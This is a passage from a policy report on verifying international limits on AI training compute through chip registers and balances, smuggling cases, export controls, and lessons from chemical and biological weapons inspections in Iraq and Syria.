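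| Server assembly | Many companies, including Supermicro and Dell | Which chips went into which server |
| Sale | Chip designers such as Nvidia, server makers, distributors | Buyer and delivery address |
| Installation | Cloud companies and other operators | Building and rack |
| Resale | Brokers and former owners | Often very little |
| Scrapping | Owners and recyclers | No common record |

A verifier should probably start counting chips after packaging. A chipmaker knows exactly how many wafers it starts, but some dies on each wafer fail, and an outsider can't calculate how many. The verifier could check the chip count against memory deliveries. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so a million H100s need five million stacks. If the memory makers delivered many more stacks than the declared chips needed, the verifier could ask where the rest went.

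Ownership is also concentrated at the data center end of the chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Counting is weakest between the factory and these large owners. According to Epoch AI, most smuggled chips appear to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies.

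The companies that dominate the early steps are based in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. Under an agreement between the United States and China, China would have to trust the records of companies in the United States and countries friendly to it, or send its own inspectors. The United States would face the same choice with Chinese factories.

SMIC is China's leading chip manufacturer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all this capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei is also building its own factories.

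Actual production has been much lower. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, partly because legal Nvidia exports paused.

### A balance for chips

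A verifier can check a country's chips with an equation much like the one for material unaccounted for (MUF):

**existing stock + production + imports − exports − retirements = chips found**

Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out. Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China in general and 3.36 million have other owners, some of them unknown.

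Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. They come from Epoch AI, which estimated in April 2026 that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total. That implies a total of about 20 million. China's 1.12 million would be 5.5% of 20.2 million, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's computing power.

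Inspectors can only count physical chips, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts in H100-equivalents. It compares each model's peak 8-bit speed with the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. A gap of 100,000 H100-equivalents could therefore be 100,000 missing H100s or about 43,000 missing TPUv7s. A usable register would have to list each chip by model and serial number before any conversion to H100-equivalents.

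The total is also out of date, since it covers sales only up to the end of 2025. In January 2026 The Decoder reported Epoch AI's total as just over 15 million. In April Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% (Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026)). It isn't clear whether the 20.2 million figure predates the correction. If it does, the 4.5 million without a named owner would fall to about 3.5 million.

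These numbers are estimates rather than counts. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from its revenue and typical prices, then divides them among customers using company statements and analysts' estimates. A chip without a named owner isn't necessarily hidden, because the "Other" category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and many government-backed projects. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

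Even honest records would leave gaps, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not be running in a data center until months later. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a large cloud company that publishes unusually detailed figures, owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but had only 781,000 in operation. An inspector who visited only its working data centers would have missed the other 71,000, which is enough to complete two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

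Retirements are the least documented term. According to the US think tank IFP, developers have kept using older chips to train leading models for about four years, but nobody publishes how many chips owners scrap. If an owner falsely reported chips as scrapped, the balance would show no gap. A verifier would need to watch the chips being destroyed, or collect the remains and check their serial numbers.

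### What a 1% gap could compute

One percent of the stock is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. At that rate, they would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days and the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in three and a half hours. With 8-bit numbers, they could be up to twice as fast.

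The table shows how accurate a world balance would have to be to rule out a hidden run at each limit.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Share of the 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.0016% |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 0.016% |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 0.16% |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 1.6% |

Today's estimates are far less accurate than this. Even for CoreWeave, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents. That range of 55,000 is larger than the 32,500 needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Better estimates based on revenue won't solve this, so the verifier needs a list of individual chips.

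A gap in the balance doesn't mean that all the missing chips are being used together. If they were H100s, 200,000 of them would draw about 280 megawatts, which would be conspicuous at one site. If they were split among 28 sites of 10 megawatts, each site would be at the edge of what satellite searches can find.

### Missing and smuggled chips

US export controls are a practical test of chip tracking. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have been getting around the rules.

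Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is one case where chip imports can be compared with the chips found on site. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports, does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

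PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that on December 8, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. The indictment expands a case against people connected with Supermicro, involving servers worth about $2.5 billion. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports an allegation that the group deceived US inspectors after the real servers had left for China. No court has yet ruled on these charges. If they are true, inspectors who only count servers can be fooled, so they also need to check the identity of the chips inside.

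Other inspections have had mixed results. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order large enough to trigger an on-site check by Nvidia, but still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If each server held eight chips, a full check would have to cover about 17,000 chips.

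China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). This gap resembles the shipper/receiver difference at Tokai. At the price per chip implied by the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. The gap supports the smuggling allegations but doesn't prove them, because countries can also classify and value goods differently.

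Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding that to the 1.12 million that Chinese companies bought legally or made at home gives about 1.8 million. A verifier who counted only the legal purchases and domestic production would miss more than a third of China's computing capacity.

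Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. On the export side, it added up the alleged cases, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at around 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range was 10 to 80%.

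On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000. The seller counts came from journalists, and the assumed sales ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each. This narrows the interval, but that is only justified if the two estimates don't share mistakes.

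The new indictment suggests that Epoch AI's list of cases may count some chips twice. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the computing capacity in the list, and in April Epoch AI treated them as separate, but some of the diverted Supermicro servers may have been meant for Megaspeed. The list may also be missing chips, since investigators keep finding new cases.

Other estimates are somewhat lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk built on their work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total.

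A single buyer with 660,000 H100-equivalents could perform 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, but the chips are divided among many buyers. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. In 90 days, one such order would be far too small to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but almost enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

### US rules on where chips go

A new US export rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Sales to qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt, but sellers must report them. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to treat an unapproved designer's chips as exempt from controls.

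These licenses and reports record where a chip is supposed to go. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after it is sold and detect whether it was diverted through other countries, but provide no way to do either.

The Chip Security Act is meant to fill that gap. It would require a way to detect when exported AI chips are diverted, which could be inspections, statements by the owner, or signals from the chip itself. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. In mid-November, Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in its annual defense act, with a final text expected in December.

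Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced. The objection is sound, because an owner who knows the inspection date can prepare for it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives did not put this in writing. Nvidia already offers customers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a chip is in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)).

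Even if the bill passes, it would be of limited use for verifying a training limit. It covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not help China check chips inside the United States.

### How a chip can show where it is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be:

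**greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2**

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur that received such an answer could rule out mainland China, which is farther away. Servers in different places can narrow the area further.

A fast answer proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because network delays also slow the answer. The method is too coarse to identify a building. Data centers in Singapore and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor are tens of kilometres apart, a distance that light covers in a fraction of a millisecond. This precision may be good enough for export controls, which are mostly about countries, but a training limit requires the verifier to know whether a chip is at a declared site.

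The check also depends on the secret key, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting it the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Ansari cites an estimate that governance mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Chips that don't respond to the check may be broken, switched off, disconnected or stolen, and the check can't show which. If 1% of the world's chips didn't respond on an ordinary day, the verifier would have 200,000 unexplained cases.

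Inspectors can do the same job with less technology. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The system could start immediately, but only if governments let the inspectors in.

Either method needs a register that links each chip's serial number to an owner and a place. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed include one. With a complete register, inspectors would not have to visit every chip. If 32,500 of 20.2 million registered chips were missing, checking about 1,400 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, according to the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use for sealed items. Some chips would be absent for innocent reasons, so a single missing chip would only be a reason to investigate further. Sampling makes a good register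 fairly easy to check, but making sure that it lists every chip is much harder.

### Why track chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers but expect chip tracking to be more reliable, for four reasons. Secret data centers may be hard to find. Finding the large buildings may not be enough, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Chips are more closely connected to the activity an agreement would restrict, since a building or a power line can serve many purposes. And only a few companies can make advanced chips.

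The evidence on electricity supports counting chips, since much of the uncertainty in estimating a site's computation from its electricity use comes from not knowing which chips it has. A list of chips sets a firm limit on how much a site could compute, whatever its cooling system or electricity supply. It also limits how much capacity could be hidden, which searching for buildings cannot do.

The export controls that failed to stop smuggling did not include routine tracking after the sale, so the smuggling cases don't show that chip tracking would fail. Koopmanschap and Barten propose a much stricter system, in which a verifier follows every new chip from fabrication to a monitored data center and governments refuse almost all transfers outside the system. They think this would be sufficient today because, in the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories involved.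 The legal and commercial obstacles may be harder than the technical ones. A treaty would also have to guard against governments that help the violator, whereas the smuggling cases involved private companies breaking their government's rules.

### What a chip count leaves out

The biggest gap is the chips sold before tracking begins. If an agreement started tomorrow, the verifier would have to find millions of existing chips through sales records, declarations and inspections. Perfect tracking of new chips would stop the stock of hidden chips from growing, and breakdowns would slowly reduce it. The hidden chips might also become obsolete, but a violator who couldn't buy new ones would have good reason to keep them running. Developers have typically stopped training leading models on a generation of chips after about four years because better chips were available.

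The count does not include consumer hardware. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly for gaming, and no verifier could track them all to people's homes. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could make these cards more useful to a violator.

A register also doesn't show who is using a chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use because they rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are available to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need less than 0.4% of that rentable capacity, and no chip would have to leave its registered location.

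Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses for billing. Ansari thinks these records could be used for monitoring now, but a customer can split its work among several providers, none of which sees the total. The November rule addresses part of this problem by requiring licenses for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that it will hurt companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The rule was not designed to limit training by American companies.

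Untracked factories could undermine the balance because their chips would be missing from the production figures. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible at present, and expect that one would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied. Known factories can also supply the wrong customers. In June two US senators asked for tighter rules to prevent companies such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026)).

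Foreign verifiers know about SMIC's factories but have no access to their production records. Koopmanschap and Barten's regime would halt production at any factory that a verifier can't track, so China would have to let inspectors into SMIC or give up its main domestic source of AI chips. Even with inspectors, the count would have to be very accurate. If SMIC made 20 million AI dies a year, which SemiAnalysis' capacity figures suggest is possible, falsely reporting 1% of them as defective would hide 200,000 usable dies a year.

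## Precursor controls in chemical and biological weapons verification

Like AI chips, most of the chemicals used to make chemical weapons have far more lawful uses than plutonium does. Industry uses thousands of tonnes of some of these chemicals, called precursors, to make plastics, pesticides and other products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, bans the weapons but lets industry keep using the chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply.

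### Schedules and thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most relevant chemicals in three schedules, roughly by how much use they have outside weapons. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, blister agents and their closest precursors, which have "very few peaceful uses", according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 contains precursors and toxic chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains those it makes in bulk.

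Separate rules cover plants that make organic chemicals outside the three schedules. These plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities" rather than their products, as the UK government (2016) explains in its guidance for companies. Some of them could switch to making weapon agents.

A plant must declare its work above one yearly amount and accept routine inspections above a second, usually higher one. The thresholds in the table come from the treaty text (the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*) and from *Thresholds*, a page by NACWC, India's authority for the convention. The numbers of sites and inspections are for 2024 and come from the OPCW (2025).

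| Category | Must declare above | Open to inspection above | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research and medicine | Any declared amount | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes (30 for some types) | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

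The lower Schedule 2 thresholds apply to a few highly toxic chemicals, and the highest applies to precursors. An AI agreement could copy this grading by setting a low threshold for chips designed to train large models and a higher one for gaming cards.

At the 2024 rate, inspectors would reach a Schedule 2 site about every five years and a Schedule 3 site about every 37. The 200 inspections that year took an average of 11 inspector-days each. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but in 108 cases they recommended adding information to the declaration, and three of the plants they visited were exempt but had incorrect declarations. So even cooperative companies often file poor declarations. With 200 visits a year, an AI inspectorate could visit each of the roughly 1,400 data centers in the proposed US energy survey once every seven years.

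### Comparing exporters' and importers' figures

Members also report how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they traded with each country in the previous year. The OPCW compares the two countries' figures and queries any difference above the declaration threshold, so it would not query a 29-tonne gap in a Schedule 3 chemical.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 807 transfers above the thresholds for 2023, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports discrepancies in 581 of 817 transfers (71%) for 2019 and notes that the rate had been steady for years.

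Bad bookkeeping probably explains nearly all of the discrepancies between countries' reports of chemical transfers. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes, including typing mistakes and confusion between litres and kilograms. Some countries use a comma as the decimal point, so "1,500 tonnes" can mean either one and a half tonnes or fifteen hundred. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the two countries report it in different years, which creates a discrepancy in both years. Customs officials may also record a country that the goods only passed through, or miss a shipment to a free port.

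Some gaps between reported exports and imports appear even when neither country has made a mistake. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting country counts a chemical in any mixture that contains more than 10% of it, while the importing country counts only mixtures above 30%. They report 25.8 and 21 tonnes, a gap of 4.8 tonnes. In another, the exporter reports 58 tonnes of a mixture under a single code, while the importer reports its two ingredients separately. This produces three discrepancies totaling 116 tonnes, although no chemical is missing.

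A country can also reply that it has checked its figures and found no error. If both countries do this, the discrepancy remains unresolved. A diverted shipment would be one of several hundred discrepancies that year, with nothing to distinguish it from a clerical error. The quantities are large enough for this to matter. Members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, records that Iraq had declared 17,657 tons of imported precursors by April 1994, and 1% of the 2023 trade is about a third of that.

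The comparison also requires figures from both the exporting and the importing country. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention. But seven members reported exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries, which do not send import figures to the OPCW.

Both governments declared 28 of the 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals in 2023. These shipments are few and small, and both governments have to notify the OPCW of each one at least 30 days in advance. An AI verifier could similarly ask the seller and the buyer to each report a chip's serial number before it ships. Relying on annual totals instead would probably produce mismatches like the existing one between Malaysian and Chinese customs figures for servers.

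### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared plants, but a member can demand a challenge inspection of any location in another member's territory, and the other country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to vote, by a three-quarters majority, to stop an inspection it considers abusive.

The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, so about five days can pass between the notice and the inspection. In the meantime, it has to record vehicles leaving the site, and inspectors can search them. Once inside, the team has up to 84 hours to inspect the site. The country may protect its secrets by covering equipment, limiting the team to randomly chosen rooms or logging off computers.

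These rules would work much better for finding chips than for finding a training run. Moving thousands of servers out in five days would take many trucks, which the inspectors could stop. But an operator could end a training run and delete the files in minutes, or finish a short run before the inspectors got in. The right to log off computers, a reasonable concession at a chemical plant, would deny inspectors most of the evidence at a data center.

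No country had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. Requesting one means publicly accusing another government, and the inspection might find nothing. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore need the right to visit undeclared sites without waiting for one government to accuse another.

### Iraq's growth medium

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, however, the UN Security Council set up a special commission for Iraq, UNSCOM, and gave it much wider powers than the OPCW has. Iraq maintained that it had done only a little biological research and had never made biological weapons.

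In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to account for the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. Growth medium is a nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, and a weapons program can use it to produce germs. The inspectors found that a purchasing office in Iraq's military industry ministry had imported 39 tonnes of it, supposedly for the health ministry. The Middle East Policy Council reports that the medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms instead of the usual packages of 100 to 500 grams.

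Sources disagree about the total. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says* gives 33 tons, while The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives 42 tonnes. The difference hardly mattered to the inspectors' argument, because any of these amounts was far more than hospitals needed.

The inspectors then asked Iraq where the medium had gone. Iraq replied that it had distributed the medium around the country for medical use, and later that both the medium and the records had been destroyed in the uprisings of 1991, as Wright (1995) reported. Some of the documents Iraq produced were forged. But the inspectors already had intelligence on the purchases, so they knew about the medium even without Iraq's records. The monitoring team found 22 tonnes unused at sites it was watching. If the total was 39 tonnes, that left 17, the amount that Down To Earth's *Unveiling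 the horrors* (1995) describes as missing.

The missing medium mattered because Iraq wanted to sell oil again. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* reports that at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift trade sanctions in March 1995, and that the evidence persuaded them Iraq was hiding a major program. Iraq gave in on July 1 and admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it still denied having put them into weapons. It admitted that too in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors could tell from the missing medium that Iraq had a program, but not how many bombs it had filled.

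The same kind of accounting later helped mislead governments. The Commonwealth Institute points out that UNSCOM listed material as "unaccounted for" when records were missing or inconsistent, which did not mean the material still existed. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British officials cited such gaps as evidence that Iraq had kept its weapons. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) searched the country afterwards and found no stockpiles, and no direct evidence that Iraq had used the medium to make anthrax after 1991.

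### Syria's chemical declarations

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve agent attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. According to the OPCW, other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The declared stock was gone, but inspectors did not believe the declaration was complete.

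Inspectors raised 26 issues with Syria's chemical weapons declaration, many involving large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and work on six more chemical agents, but only seven issues had been resolved by the end of 2024. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research center in Barzah, and six years later they still had no satisfactory explanation.

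After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look beyond the sites Syria had declared. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

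Syria's new government corrected the declaration in June, adding a production facility and two storage sites, and the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August (Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026)). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on November 26 (Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026)). Some evidence is gone even though the new government is cooperating. Syria's foreign minister says the old government hid or destroyed records, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could explain them.

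Most of the open issues in Syria concerned agents and munitions, whereas the accounting in Iraq covered inputs. But the Syrian case still shows how much inspectors can prove from a discrepancy without access. Their suspicions were right for more than a decade, but they could not prove them until the government changed.

### Three conditions for a useful input account

Tracking growth medium worked in Iraq because lawful demand was small and well known, the purchases left records outside the country, and inspectors could follow up. AI chips come closest to meeting these conditions, and cooling water is the furthest from meeting them.

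| Condition | Growth medium | AI chips | Electricity | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, well-known lawful demand | Yes | Large, but mostly from known companies | Very large | Very large, and a violator may need none |
| Foreign records of purchases | Yes | For most chips | Rarely | No |
| Inspectors can follow up | Yes, under UNSCOM's powers | Chips last and have serial numbers | Only the site remains | Only the site remains |

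A verifier can tolerate a rough estimate of lawful demand if the suspicious quantity is many times larger. With electricity, the suspicious quantity is far smaller. The 98 gigawatt-hours in the H100 example are about 1/1,800 of what US data centers used in 2023, so even a small error in estimating lawful use would hide them. Water is a worse measure still, because a dry-cooled site evaporates none.

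Chips don't meet this condition well either. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days needs only 0.16% of the world's stock, and lawful AI work uses most of the rest. An unknown company's order for 30,000 chips might look as odd as a hospital's order for drums of nutrients, but the same order from Microsoft would not. A complete register would partly make up for this, because the verifier would no longer need to estimate how many chips lawful users want.

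Most chips leave records in several countries, so destroying the buyer's invoice doesn't remove the seller's copy. Electricity and water usually come from domestic suppliers. Imported gas for on-site generators may leave a foreign record, but the same fuel could have gone to any power plant.

A country can escape this condition by making the input itself. An Iraqi scientist told the Iraq Survey Group that her team had researched homemade growth medium to get around sanctions. The chips that SMIC makes for Huawei in China are a much larger example.

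Inspectors could find 22 tonnes of growth medium years after Iraq bought it because it was still there. Chips also last, but electricity is used up and cooling water evaporates, so an inspector following up an unusual electricity or water bill has to rely on what is still in the building. However, a missing chip may be anywhere, while a bill gives the inspector an address to visit.

Following up also requires authority, whichever input inspectors track. UNSCOM had that authority because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and neither the United States nor China would accept inspections on those terms. Following up takes time as well. Iraq's admission came more than six months after the inspectors discovered the purchases, and about seven years after the medium arrived. Chip accounting at that speed could expose a hidden cluster, but the cluster would probably already have finished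 a 90-day training run.

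## How efficiency gains and multi-site training weaken the signals

According to the one open study of the question, an outsider can expect to recognize a data center by its cooling only if it draws about 10 megawatts or more. But developers can do more with 10 megawatts every year. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic reduce the electricity needed for each FLOP. Better training methods, better data, and training on a stronger model's answers reduce the FLOP needed for each capability. A developer can therefore stay under a FLOP limit and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

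### More computation per joule

The energy efficiency of the best AI chips, measured in peak 16-bit operations per joule, has historically doubled every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The H100 reaches 1.4 trillion operations per joule, and Meta's MTIA, the most efficient chip in the comparison, reaches 2.1 trillion. The measurement dates from October 2024, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which includes data from September 2026, still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year.

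A comparison of Nvidia's H100 with Rubin, which came out about four years later, suggests that the rate of efficiency gain depends heavily on the number format. In the 10²⁶ FLOP example, Rubin cuts electricity use from 98 to 43 gigawatt-hours at 16 bits, a gain of only 23% a year. At 8 bits, the gain is 49% a year if Rubin reaches 40% utilization and 25% if it reaches only 20%. So 40% a year is a reasonable middle figure, but the true rate for any particular pair of chips could be far from it.

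### Shorter numbers

Newer chips, too, gain less speed from shorter numbers than their data sheets suggest. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that Blackwell chips trained 1.33 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and 1.59 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit run kept the model's last four layers at 16 bits to protect accuracy. These figures come from the chips' maker. The energy saving would match the gain in speed only if the chips drew the same power in every format.

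Training at 8 bits does not seem to reduce the quality of the resulting model. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports results that matched 16-bit training for models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens of text. Leading models are much larger, but Epoch AI believes most of the largest runs already use 8-bit numbers.

Lower-precision number formats can speed up training only a little more. Going from 8 to 4 bits would bring a one-time gain of about 20%, based on NVIDIA's figures. New formats have taken three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). At that pace, if every future halving brought another 20%, the gain would average about 5% a year, and only two halvings are possible after 4 bits.

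### Less computation for the same capability

Software improves much faster than hardware, and its progress is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% credible interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He counts better data as well as better algorithms, and stresses that the guess is his own.

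Researchers usually estimate this rate by finding models that reached the same capability at different times and comparing their training compute. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over long periods, so the result can depend on just a few models. One comparison implied that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year, which is implausible. A more believable one sets OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3, which took about the same training compute but did far worse on a broad test of knowledge. It implies a two- to fivefold fall a year.

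Other estimates cluster at the lower end of Ho's interval. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year, including one from *The Price of Progress* (2025). That estimate is based on the prices of open models, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, so it describes the cost of running models and is only indirect evidence about training them. Threefold a year seems a sensible cautious figure and tenfold a plausible fast one.

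A small hidden site might benefit less than these averages suggest. Part of the gain comes from carefully prepared data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. Another part appears only in large runs. In one experiment that Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some innovations even make small runs worse. A violator who shrinks a run would lose some of these gains, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the size of the loss in going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP is unknown.

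### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The 3% does not include the compute used to train the teacher, but a violator would not have to repeat that training if someone else had already done it.

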